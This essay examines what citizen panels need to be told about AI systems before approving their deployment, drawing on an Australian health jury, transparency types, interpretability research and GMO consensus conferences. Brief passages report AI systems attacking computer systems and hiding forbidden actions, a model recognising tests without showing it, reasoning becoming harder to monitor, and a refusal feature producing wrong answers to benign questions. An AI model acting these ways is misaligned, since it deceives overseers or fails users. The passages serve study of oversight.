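# What the public needs to be told about an AI model to deliberate about its deployment

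## Deployment decisions, citizen panels and the kinds of transparency

Hospitals, councils and governments that are considering using an artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes ask a panel of citizens for advice. Such a panel is a mini-public, a small group picked to reflect a wider population. Its members learn about an issue and then take part in public deliberation, which means they discuss the reasons and evidence, and are willing to change their minds, before they reach a judgement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a database of these processes. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) found that only a few of the database's 733 cases up to 2023 dealt with AI.

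One of those few took place in Australia in March and April 2023. Researchers at the University of Wollongong asked thirty people under what circumstances, if any, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The briefing material (the written or filmed information that organisers give to members of a mini-public) contained four cases. Carolan, Frost and colleagues describe one of them in *Community Jury on Artificial Intelligence in Health*: IDx-DR, a machine that checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, a retinal condition that can cause blindness.

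Two algorithms run inside the machine. One checks that the photographs of the patient's retina are good enough, and the other looks in them for signs of "more than mild" retinopathy. The operator, who might be a family doctor or an optometrist, gets the result within a minute. In early studies the machine's result matched a human specialist's 87% of the time when the specialist saw retinopathy, and 91% when the specialist saw none. Natural frequencies express such risks as counts of people out of a stated group. In these terms, the machine misses about 13 of every 100 people in whom a specialist would see retinopathy, and wrongly flags about 9 of every 100 in whom a specialist would see none.

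If a juror had asked the company to "make the model transparent", the company could have published its source code, which it had patented and kept private. It could have explained what the model looks for in a photograph; Carolan and colleagues note that the developers trained it on the same changes a specialist would look for. It could also have said what happens to patients' data, which was unclear. But it could not have said whether the machine prevents loss of sight, because there was no evidence on that yet.

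The jurors' own questions were just as varied. A companion document, the University of Wollongong's *Community Jury on Artificial Intelligence in Health*, lists 77 numbered entries put to the four expert witnesses, many containing several questions. Jurors asked what it means for an AI to "learn" and whether neural networks resemble brains. They also asked whether a system performs equally well across ethnic groups, whether patients would know that a machine had examined them, who decides to adopt a particular product, and who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. One asked what a remote clinic would do if the machine broke down. These are all reasonable requests for transparency, but no single document would answer them all.

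### What a deployment decision is about

A deployment decision is a choice about whether to use an AI system and, if so, where, for whom and under what conditions. For example, a panel could sensibly approve letting doctors in remote towns use a system to screen adults with diabetes, on condition that a specialist confirms every positive result, but reject buying the same system for every clinic in the country.

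Organisers do not always put the whole decision to a panel. *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, reports that Cambridgeshire residents had stopped asking whether local government should use AI and were asking where it was the right tool. That may well be how the residents saw it, but a panel asked only "where" loses the option of answering "nowhere", which the words "if any" kept open for the Australians.

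A decision to deploy AI is about a system, which includes the model (the trained program) and the software, staff and rules through which people use it. In breast screening, the uses of AI that Gatting (2024) lists include replacing the second of two human readers of a mammogram, assisting a reader, and sorting scans as a triage tool. The same model could do all three jobs with the same accuracy on a test set, but its mistakes would have different consequences. If the model misses a cancer as second reader, the human first reader could still catch it. If it misses one during triage, and the clinic's rules are to file low-risk scans immediately, perhaps no person will look at the scan.

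Staff habits are part of the system too. The Australian briefing booklet distinguished assistive AI, which helps people decide, from autonomous AI, which completes a task without them. A juror asked whether an assistive system might become autonomous in practice once its operator came to trust it. Information about the model alone would not answer that question.

### How the panels work

The OECD sorts mini-publics into 12 models, which Česnulaitytė sets out in *Models of representative deliberative processes*. Three of them come up repeatedly in debates about technology: the consensus conference, the citizens' jury and the citizens' assembly.

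Members of a consensus conference have the most control. The panel has about 10 to 20 people, according to Involve's practitioners' guide *Consensus Conference*, and organisers choose them for variety because so few people cannot form a statistical sample. Members read an information pack and write the questions at preparatory weekends. They also help choose the expert witnesses. In the four-day programme described in Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010), the experts answer the panel's questions on the first day, and the audience joins the discussion on the second. The panel then writes a report, which has to represent a consensus, and reads it aloud to the experts, the audience and the press on the last morning.

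The Danish Board of Technology, established by the Danish parliament, developed the consensus conference by adapting an American procedure for experts. It held its first conference with lay citizens in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. In *The Consensus Conference*, Klüver (2025) believes the format was the first to give citizens a direct role in advising a parliament.

In a citizens' jury, the organisers normally set the question, and members hear witnesses over several days before they answer it. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size as 25 to 35 members. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, reports that the average jury lasts 4.1 days, spread over five weeks.

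*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports in detail the steps that the Australian jury on AI followed. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households, and 109 eligible people (1.8%) replied. An algorithm then selected a group of them that resembled the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Thirty people started and 28 took part in the final deliberations, each paid 1,015 Australian dollars. Carter and colleagues accept that, with so few replies, the jurors may still have been more interested in civic matters than their neighbours, despite the balanced selection. For fifteen days the jurors read, watched videos and put questions to the experts online. They then met for three days in Sydney and drafted recommendations in their own words. Each recommendation needed the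 support of at least 24 jurors.

The research team supplied most of the information. Its website, the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, lists the witnesses' topics: what AI is and how it works, how doctors screen and diagnose now, the benefits of medical AI, and its potential harms. So only one witness in four spoke mainly about the technology itself. After ten days the jurors said what they still didn't know, and the researchers looked for material to fill those gaps.

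Other juries divide the work differently. Pop Stefanija and Heyman asked about 20 Brussels residents how an imaginary AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. An outside organisation recruited the jurors, facilitators and witnesses, and agreed the question, scenario and choice of witnesses with the researchers.

A citizens' assembly is usually a larger version of the same thing, sometimes with a hundred members or more. Česnulaitytė records that the model began in Canada. A public authority usually sets the question, the organisers arrange the speakers, and members work in small groups before voting on recommendations together. The names are used loosely, though. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held by a Swiss technical university in November 2025, which produced 20 proposals. It had 40 members, closer in size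 to the Australian jury than to a big national assembly. Comparing panels by who set the question and who chose the witnesses is safer than comparing them by name.

### Seven things that "transparency" can mean

The table sets out the main kinds of transparency, with the eye-screening machine as the example. In the table, weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Publishing them lets other people run the model. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. An explanation of a decision is narrower and covers why a system gave a particular output in a particular case. Model cards and system cards are documents in which a developer describes a model or system, its intended uses, test results and limits. An impact assessment sets out whom a particular use of a system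 would affect, how, and what the people in charge would do about the risks.

| Kind of transparency | What it reveals | To whom it is mainly useful | For the eye-screening machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model itself, ready to run and test | Researchers and engineers with computers and test data | Outside teams could try it on photographs from Australian patients |
| Mechanistic interpretability | What the model's internal parts compute | Researchers looking for hidden faults | Whether the model reacts to damage in the retina or to something irrelevant in the picture |
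| Explanation of a decision | Why one case had the result it had | The person affected, their doctor, anyone hearing an appeal | Which part of the photograph led to a referral |
| Model card or system card | Intended uses, test results, known limits | Buyers, developers, regulators, specialist journalists | The 87% and 91% figures, the patients behind them, and the eye diseases it does not look for |
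| Impact assessment | Who gains, who bears the risks, what safeguards exist | Public bodies, affected groups, oversight bodies | Whether remote towns get more eye checks, and whether specialists there can treat the people it flags |
| Notice that AI is in use | The bare fact that a machine is involved | The person in front of it | A line on the consent form |
| Disclosure of who decides and who answers for harm | Who approves, pays, monitors and compensates | Citizens, legislators, people seeking redress | The company accepts legal responsibility for accuracy; who chooses to buy the machine is a separate matter |

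These kinds of transparency cannot replace one another. A juror with the weights, the code and a complete account of the model's inner workings could still not know who pays when the model misses a case. A liability clause would tell the juror that, but it would not explain why the model fails on certain photographs.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes the same distinction. It describes systems so opaque that the reasons for their results are unclear and, separately, people who do not know that AI is affecting them. It also criticises the freedom large developers have to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their products. Better interpretability might help with the opacity, but it would not inform people that AI is affecting them or change the contracts that assign liability.

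One weakness of notices is that they have to be short. The usual remedy is tiered disclosure, in which everyone affected gets a short notice and anyone who wants more can look up fuller information. Unlike most readers, members of a citizen panel have days to study the fuller version and can question witnesses about it.

Citizens need disclosure for deliberation, meaning information published to help them judge a deployment decision rather than to help engineers, users or regulators with their own tasks. It draws on most rows of the table. It also needs information that may not appear in any of them, such as the system's cost, other ways of reaching the same goal, and a frank list of what nobody knows.

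### When deliberation is meaningful

A disclosure has worked if the panel can use it to deliberate meaningfully. As a practical test, participants should be able to say what is proposed, compare it with the alternatives, give reasons based on correct facts, and challenge what they are told.

In the eye-screening example, jurors who can say what is proposed know that the machine looks for one disease and will not pick up others that a specialist might notice. One alternative is the present arrangement, in which people with diabetes should have an eye check at least every two years, traditionally with a specialist. Another is cheaper or easier access to those specialists. A juror who supports the machine because it "prevents blindness" has the facts wrong, since no study had shown that, but it is defensible to support it because it could find disease earlier in people who now skip their checks.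 The claim that the machine works for people of all ancestries is harder to judge. Carolan and colleagues attribute it to the company, so a juror can correctly say that the company makes the claim, but would go beyond the evidence by treating it as an established result.

To challenge evidence, a citizen panel needs more than time for questions. Carolan and colleagues told the jurors that the early studies had independent managers, but also that the company, or people with an interest in it, had funded or written most of the research. A panel with the power to challenge this evidence could ask how both statements can be true, get an answer, and call for another witness if the answer was poor.

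The OECD's criteria for evaluating deliberation, which Frost and colleagues turned into a checklist, support the four parts of the test. Under those criteria, members should weigh alternatives and trade-offs, justify their views, use a range of accurate evidence, and be able to ask for more information. The full checklist is much wider and includes recruitment, facilitation and privacy, so a panel might pass the four-part test and still be unrepresentative. It might also pass and then reject the system, because the test covers only how members reach a verdict.

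The test is hard to apply. Frost and colleagues used questionnaires, transcripts and planning documents to evaluate the Australian jury, and found evidence that it had met 67 of 77 items, but three of the four evaluators had helped to plan and moderate it. The choice of evidence matters as much as the choice of evaluator. A questionnaire can show that jurors felt well informed, but people can feel well informed and still have the facts wrong. For the third part of the test, a transcript in which a juror correctly states the machine's error rate and uses it in an argument is better evidence than questionnaire answers.

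## How disclosure for public debate differs from mechanistic interpretability

A juror can quote the eye-screening machine's error rate correctly, and build a sound argument on it, without knowing how the machine reads a photograph. Some jurors will want to know anyway, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability work hard to find out such things about AI models. But a simple argument suggests that their findings could not settle whether a hospital should buy the machine:

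1. Citizens who judge a deployment decision have to weigh what the system is for, what its effects would be, what the alternatives are and who answers for harm.
2. An account of what the model computes internally contains none of these things.
3. Such an account therefore cannot, by itself, inform the decision.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two premises, and both have weak spots.

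### What citizens have to weigh

The premise about what citizens weigh fits a common view of what people in a democracy owe each other. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, hold that people who want to impose a decision on others must give them reasons they can understand. A health service that installs the machine imposes it on patients, so it owes them such reasons. It could tell them that people in remote towns are skipping their eye checks, which a patient could dispute. Nobody would install the machine only because its network detects small haemorrhages in its later layers, even if that is true.

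Public bodies often fail to publish facts about an algorithm that are not contained in the model itself. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) cites work by Brauneis and Goodman on what remains obscure about government algorithms, including their public purpose, the contract terms on who owns the data, and the plans for checking results later.

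A panel may also have to consider whether the system can give people reasons that they could use in an appeal. Someone who loses a benefit may feel entitled to a reason, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a clerk would, and English citizens' juries gave explanation more weight in hiring and criminal justice than in medicine. But the panel can use sample letters and the appeal rules to check whether claimants will get a usable explanation, so it doesn't need interpretability for this.

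### What an account of the inside leaves out

Nobody can learn from a network's weights why a health service wants the network, what cheaper visits to specialists would have achieved instead, or who has agreed to compensate a patient. The premise about internal computation is clearly true for purposes, alternatives and responsibility.

Effects are harder to separate from a model's internal workings, because an account of those workings can be evidence about effects. If a researcher discovered that the eye-screening model reacted to the make of the camera as well as to damage in the retina, they would have good grounds to expect trouble in clinics with different cameras. But effects also depend on the job people give the model. The breast-screening model, for example, could serve as a second reader or a triage tool.

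Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, mentions a more unusual exception, which is that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights. A panel that took this seriously would also weigh effects on the model, and some of the evidence might have to come from inside the model. A panel on eye screening probably doesn't need to consider this.

Another possible objection is that the argument works only because interpretability is still immature. Experts disagree about how far the field can progress. Murray-Rust and colleagues think researchers are unlikely to establish precisely which inputs or parameters led a language model to choose a particular word. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but after ordinary design improvements,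 Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Even if Cammarata is right, and anyone can one day look up what every part of the eye-screening model does, the questions about purposes, alternatives and liability will remain. The argument therefore doesn't depend on interpretability being difficult.

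Neither an error rate nor a diagram of the network can inform the decision by itself, because neither includes purposes, alternatives or liability rules. But an error rate already describes what happens to patients, at least to patients like those in the study, whereas a finding about the inside of a model needs much more work before a citizen can use it.

### From a finding to a fact that a citizen can use

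Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129), roughly what random guessing would score.

To find out why, the researchers looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can link to a concept, and at attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. Features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusing requests, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When the researchers weakened a single refusal feature, accuracy returned to 93%, or about 120 questions. That intervention is the most convincing part of the work because it is good evidence that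 the feature helps cause the wrong answers and doesn't merely accompany them.

The statement "A refusal feature lowers attention to the correct option" would not help a panel decide whether a hospital should let patients ask a chatbot about their medicines. Someone would have to restate it as a description of behaviour: when a question sounds dangerous, the model may give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

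The hospital, or an outside assessor, then has to check whether the chatbot on offer does this, since it may run on a newer model. Patients don't write two-option questions with a threat attached, so a more realistic test is a parent asking how many tablets would be dangerous for a child. Testers can put such questions to both the chatbot and the present service, perhaps a telephone line to a pharmacist, and count the wrong answers from each. The hospital also has to explain who would catch a wrong answer, and who would be liable if nobody did.

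To use invented numbers, the panel might learn that the chatbot wrongly answers 30 of every 1,000 questions that mention an overdose, that the telephone line wrongly answers 10, and that nobody checks the chatbot's answers before patients read them. Jurors can debate this information, and could reject the chatbot or accept it on condition that it passes every such question to a pharmacist.

The internal finding would still be useful. Accuracy recovered when the researchers turned down one feature, so the model evidently already had the information it needed. If the company promised to solve the problem by training the model on more medical textbooks, a witness who knew of the finding could tell the jurors that this was probably the wrong fix.

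But nobody needed to look inside the model to discover that its score had fallen from 129 to 62. Ordinary testing was enough.

### What interpretability can deliver now

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text has worked better, and Anthropic now runs monitors that use such tools on deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar retreat from full reverse-engineering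 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates numbers from inside a language model into text. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn a list of these numbers into a passage of text, and a second copy to turn that text back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for producing numbers close to the originals. It does not explicitly reward text for being readable or faithful to the model, but the passages still became more informative as training went on. The researchers used other methods to confirm the findings they reported.

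Such tools weaken one of the usual reasons for keeping interpretability results from lay people, which is that they couldn't read them. But they also make it easier to mislead a panel. A fluent paragraph about what the model was "thinking" might give jurors a false sense of understanding, which a page of numbers would not, and jurors have no way to tell a faithful translation from one that merely sounds plausible.

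Lindsey sees a public use for the work. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden, and Lindsey says there is a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment." Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Investigations into its causes begin after something has gone wrong, whereas a panel usually deliberates beforehand. But a later panel's briefing material could include the results as part of the product's history.

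### Behaviour that nobody has tested

The argument so far depends on ordinary tests being able to show citizens what a system will do, and a defender of interpretability should challenge that assumption. Testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet, and a sufficiently capable model may behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. An error rate from the tests would then be accurate for the tests but misleading about real use.

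Some evidence supports this worry. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output gave no sign of this.

Reading what a model writes may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring could degrade as AI develops. If citizens have to weigh a model's effects and outside tests can no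 longer establish them, the decision may depend on evidence from inside the model after all.

Evidence from inside the model matters, but it changes the experts' work more than the citizens'. It would reach a citizens' panel as a checked statement about reliability. For a system that handles benefit claims, the statement might read: "Testers found no sign that the system behaves better during tests. Their method caught eight of the ten faults that other researchers had planted, and nobody has tried it on claims in languages other than English." Panel members can weigh that without examining the model's internals. They can ask who did the testing and what happened with the other two faults.

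The reply holds only if the panel has reason to believe the checker and someone has measured the method's failures. Where experts disagree about what the internal evidence means, the panel should hear both sides, because a single reassuring sentence would hide the disagreement. If no one can vouch for the system outside the tested conditions, the panel needs to be told so. It might then approve a small trial or refuse.

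How much a panel needs evidence about a model's internal workings depends on the system. The eye-screening machine sorts photographs, and the main danger is that a clinic will use it on photographs unlike those in the studies. A local trial would probably reveal that problem. An agent that can browse the internet and run code on a council's computers is much harder to test, so a panel considering it should want evidence about its internal workings, if anyone can supply it.

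### How much citizens have to understand

Citizens who accept a checked statement are relying on experts. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012) that they have little choice. Democratic discussion covers the aims a society should pursue, the means, and the consequences, which is too much for everyone to master, so the labour has to be divided. As Ivanković (2015) summarises this view in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, citizens stay in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims, including the trade-offs between values, while experts work out the means. Citizens also check, indirectly, that policy follows the aims they chose.

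Knowledge passes between the two groups along a chain of people who partly understand each other. In Christiano's example, an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to citizens. For a medical AI system, the chain might run from an interpretability researcher to a safety tester, then the hospital's head of eye services, and then the panel.

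John Parkinson, who wrote the last chapter of the book containing Christiano's essay, has doubts about one of these links. Mansbridge and colleagues report in the opening chapter that he thinks news media have little incentive to pass on the arguments and information from citizens' forums, because their audiences don't find them interesting enough. Two Canadian provinces held referendums on proposals from citizens' assemblies. The proposal won 58% of the vote in British Columbia and 37% in Ontario, where the press spent less time on how the assembly had worked. Two cases can't show that the coverage made the difference. A citizen panel shortens the chain because its members can question the experts themselves, but the step most likely to fail is getting the panel's reasons to everyone who wasn't in the room.

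Read strictly, Christiano's view would also require citizens to give up some of their aims by leaving deployment choices to experts. Whether to screen eyes with a machine or with more specialists is a question about means, so citizens would say how much they value early detection, equal access and contact with a human doctor, and experts would choose the method. But people also disagree about means because of their values. Even if a machine that works alone and one that only advises a doctor prevent the same amount of blindness, they differ in whether a patient talks to anyone and who is blamed for mistakes.

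Christiano's reason for the division is also weaker inside a panel. Christiano concedes that most voters can't know enough about means, and *values only voting* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, takes this as support for a gloomy view of voters in general. But part of Christiano's explanation, taken from the economist Anthony Downs, is that one vote has almost no effect on an election, so studying isn't worth a voter's time. The Australian jurors had good reason to study, even if they could never catch up with the specialists, because each was one of only about thirty and the organisers paid them for their time.

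Ivanković raises a different problem, that people who know how presentation affects choice can use that knowledge to steer citizens' decisions. People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. "The machine finds 87 of every 100 people with the disease" and "the machine misses 13 of every 100" state the same fact, but a panel that hears only the first may judge the machine more kindly than one that hears only the second, so briefing material should give both.

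Other theorists ask less of citizens. Beerbohm, in *The Division of Democratic Labor*, argues that people can responsibly save effort by relying on credentialed experts for the factual beliefs they need to make judgements about justice. On that view, disclosure should help people choose whom to rely on, so a witness's qualifications, past record and funding matter more than a tutorial on neural networks. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without shortcuts*, is suspicious of institutional shortcuts, including handing decisions to randomly selected citizens, because the rest of the public would have to defer to them blindly. If Lafont is right, informing thirty jurors is not enough, and everyone else should be able to see and dispute the same material.

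Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the public should participate more in AI decisions. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Himmelreich argues that many of these decisions don't need special democratic approval, that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, and that it takes time and money in ways that can be unjust. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that already govern us more democratic. This is a reasonable case against holding a panel on every product a hospital buys. It is less persuasive once a public body has decided to hold one, because a badly informed panel costs almost as much as a well informed one. The agencies Himmelreich wants to reform also need most of the same facts as a panel would.

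Evans and Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*, give the account that seems to me most useful for panels, because it sets lay people a task they can do. They separate the technical part of a controversy, in which people with relevant expertise try to establish what is true, from the political part, in which citizens decide what to do about it. Citizens can do the political part without becoming experts, but they have to judge the experts. They can tell from everyday experience when a witness contradicts himself, has a stake in the answer or promises something too good to be true. Local experience also helps. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear site and remembered its accidents had reason to doubt official assurances that might have satisfied people elsewhere.

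Jurors can ask who funded the studies of the eye-screening machine without knowing anything about retinas. But a company with a financial interest may be telling the truth, and a disinterested professor may be wrong, so jurors who look only at motives will sometimes reject good evidence. They need the results as well as the names of the funders.

Evans and Plows also want jurors who start with no strong views or special knowledge. People who have lived with a disease for years would instead be expert witnesses. Murray-Rust and colleagues would rather involve such people in designing and controlling the system. For a panel meant to represent the wider public, I think patients should be witnesses, provided that they get as much time to speak as the engineers.

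### When openness is useful

On any of these views, publishing information is different from informing people. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow a distinction from David Heald, who has written on transparency in government. Transparency is nominal if an organisation releases its documents but the audience cannot process them, and effective only if the audience can understand and use them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more information alone does little for trust. She sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which called for "intelligent openness", meaning that information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. For the eye-screening machine, this roughly means that jurors can find the studies, follow the results, judge how far to trust them (which includes knowing who funded the studies), and use them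 for their own purposes, such as comparing the machine with today's eye checks.

Whether a document passes the four tests depends on the reader. An interpretability paper on a developer's website may pass all four for another researcher, who can follow the method and repeat the experiment, but may only be accessible to a juror. We therefore can't judge whether a company is "transparent" without specifying to whom.

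In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure changes behaviour when it becomes part of how people already make decisions and the organisations disclosing the information respond to their choices. Restaurants in Los Angeles have to display a hygiene grade in the window. Diners see it as they choose where to eat, and an owner who loses customers over a bad grade has a reason to clean the kitchen.

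A panel's choices are more complicated than a diner's, but it too needs information that bears on its options before it chooses. If one option is to use the machine only where a specialist confirms every positive result, the panel needs to know before the vote how many specialists there are and how long patients wait for them. Unlike a diner, though, someone with diabetes in a town with a single clinic can't go elsewhere, so the conditions the panel sets matter more than any notice on the clinic's door.

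In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the belief that people who can look inside an algorithm will understand it and be able to control it. Murray-Rust and colleagues recount several of the objections: people can see a system without understanding it, the system may change while they are looking at it, and visibility can harm the people it exposes or strengthen organisations that don't deserve trust. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions that make it work, than into its code.

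The point about change is the most practical one for a citizen panel. If the company updates the eye-screening model six months after the vote, the jurors will have approved a version that is no longer in use. They could make approval lapse after a major update until someone repeats the tests. The call to look across the system also supports the original argument, because the purchaser, the operator and the specialist are all outside the model.

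Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful when it relates to people's lived experience, people can act on it, and someone can technically produce it. They judge these qualities for particular people in particular situations. A freedom of information request may be useless to a resident who can't interpret the response but powerful for an organised group that can. An explanation that helps a doctor may benefit the patient only through better care.

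The requirement that people can act on information is the hardest for organisers to meet. If a council has already signed the contract, the panel can do little, even with excellent briefing material. But people don't always need to understand the system fully to act on what they're told. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Walmsley's argument that people can contest a decision without knowing exactly how a machine reached it. A patient whom the machine has cleared can still ask for a specialist's opinion, and a panel can insist that every patient has that right.

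Murray-Rust and colleagues' paper is conceptual and doesn't test the definition on citizens. They are mainly concerned with people about whom a system is already making decisions, and they prefer information that arrives as those decisions happen. Panel members usually judge a system before it is in use, often on behalf of people unlike themselves, so they have no experience of it to draw on. The nearest substitute is probably testimony from people in a place that already uses the system, such as a patient it referred and one whose disease it missed.

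## What lay panels on earlier technologies asked

Theorists disagree about how much citizens ought to know, but it is easier to establish what lay people ask when they are invited to judge a technology. The record is longest for genetic engineering. At least 19 consensus conferences took place outside Denmark before the end of 1999. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, count 12 on genetic technologies, 10 of them on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in food and farming.

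Marris and Joly think that many governments turned to panels because their usual procedures had failed to settle a public dispute. By then companies had developed the crops and begun to sell them. This timing influenced the panels' questions, since people who discover that a new kind of food is already in the shops are likely to ask who approved it.

### Fifty-five discussion groups in five countries

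The broadest evidence comes from PABE, a research project funded by the European Commission. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) describes how teams in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain each recruited 11 focus groups of 6 to 11 people between September 1998 and November 1999. Some groups met twice, for a total of 70 two-hour sessions. The teams tried to exclude farmers, people with training in biology and anyone who worked in biotechnology or the media.

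Recruiters in every country except Germany mentioned only changes in food, so that nobody would read up on genetics or stay away for fear of a technical discussion. In the standard session, the facilitator spent the first half-hour on food and farming in general, then asked what the term "GMO" brought to mind, gave a short definition, and introduced examples one at a time, such as maize that kills an insect pest. Participants heard typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group only in the last half-hour. The researchers supplied little information because they wanted to see what knowledge people would bring.

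Twelve questions kept coming up. In slightly shortened form, they were:

1. Why do we need GMOs, and what good do they do?
2. Who gains from them?
3. Who decided to develop them, and how?
4. Why did nobody tell us properly before they reached our food?
5. Why do we have no real choice about buying and eating them?
6. Are regulators strong enough to stand up to large companies?
7. Can regulators make their controls work in practice?
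8. Has anyone assessed the risks seriously, and who did it, and how?
9. Has anyone assessed the long-term effects?
10. How did decision-makers allow for the things that nobody can know?
11. What is the plan if something unforeseen goes wrong?
12. Who will answer for the harm, and how?

The researchers summarized many hours of discussion in this list and don't report how many groups raised each question. Participants had arguments for and against GMOs, and mostly left these as open questions. But they tended to become more hostile as a session went on, which Marris and colleagues attribute to the lack of satisfactory answers.

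None of the twelve questions is about how scientists modify a gene. Participants readily admitted that they knew little about this. In the summary of *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) conclude that this ignorance did not explain people's reactions, because their main worries did not depend on false beliefs about genetics. Participants drew on what they knew about plants and insects, how often staff fail to follow rules, and, most of all, how the authorities had behaved in the past. Many mentioned BSE, or mad cow disease. They regarded it as a normal example of how officials handle a risk, and expected officials to act the same way again.

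Everyday knowledge sometimes led people to ask good scientific questions. People who had seen bees fly from field to field doubted that anyone could keep modified genes in one place. Others asked whether maize that kills a pest would also kill harmless insects, even in countries where the public debate had not yet raised the issue. Marris and colleagues note that experts had left some of these harms out of their early risk assessments and examined them only later.

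The conclusion about ignorance is convincing as an account of the reasons people gave, but weaker as a prediction of what they would have thought if they had known more, because no group was taught genetics for comparison. One group in each country had scientific training in other subjects, but its members understood genetic modification no better than the other participants.

The results were also surprisingly similar in all five countries. Since the teams shared a script and many assumptions, the script may have produced some of the similarity. Marris and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation, but they accept that only research by other teams could settle the question. Consensus conferences are a useful comparison because other people organised them and the members had days of teaching before giving their views.

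### Questions that panels wrote themselves

*Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) contrasts the consensus conference, where members write the questions, with the planning cell, a German format where the organisers and the commissioning body set the topics beforehand. The questions from a consensus conference are therefore better evidence of what citizens want to know, although members write them after reading the organisers' papers and hearing their lecturers.

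The National Committees for Research Ethics' *Fast Salmon and Technoburgers* (1997) prints an unusually complete list of the questions asked at Norway's first lay panel conference. Sixteen people aged 18 to 72 met in Oslo in October 1996 to consider genetically modified food, which was not yet on sale in Norway. Over two earlier weekends, they had heard two lecturers and drawn up 30 questions, 13 of them with sub-questions. They asked how scientists modify genes, who finances the research, whether higher production would benefit the people who need it, and who would be responsible if a product did harm despite all the controls. They also asked whether scientists were in a position to ask the "right" questions. Fifteen experts each received four to six questions about two weeks before the conference.

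The panel's main conclusion was that Norway did not need modified food, because Norwegians already had enough good food to choose from, and that the country could wait.

The British panel of 1994 also had 16 members, among them a road sweeper and an airline pilot, according to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Times Higher Education reported that they spent two weekends reducing their concerns about plant biotechnology to seven key questions. At the second weekend, according to *Getting a taste of things to come* (Watts, 1994), they wanted to know why anyone needed the technology, what it would do to developing countries, who could claim to own a plant's genes, how shoppers could be sure the food was safe, and how governments should regulate the technology. They also asked about military uses. The organisers had given them a list of 26 experts, but members soon wanted other names.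 By Sunday afternoon, one of their chief worries was not knowing who could tell them what they needed to know.

For several other conferences, the final report is the best guide to what members cared about. It is weaker evidence than a list of questions, because members wrote it after hearing from the experts. The French panel of 1998 organised its report on GMOs under health, the economy, the environment, law and politics. It asked for new laws to make someone liable for harm discovered later. Marris and Joly point out that liability had been a minor issue in the French debate until then, so on this point the panel did more than repeat what the newspapers were discussing.

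The Swiss panel of 1999 used almost the same headings and added ethics and research (Mirenowicz 2001, *Conferences de consensus et innovation*). In Denmark that year, a panel of 14 citizens preferred strict rules to a ban. According to Participedia, their concerns included monopolies and whether developing countries would get access to the crops, and they thought modified foods so far offered few or no direct advantages.

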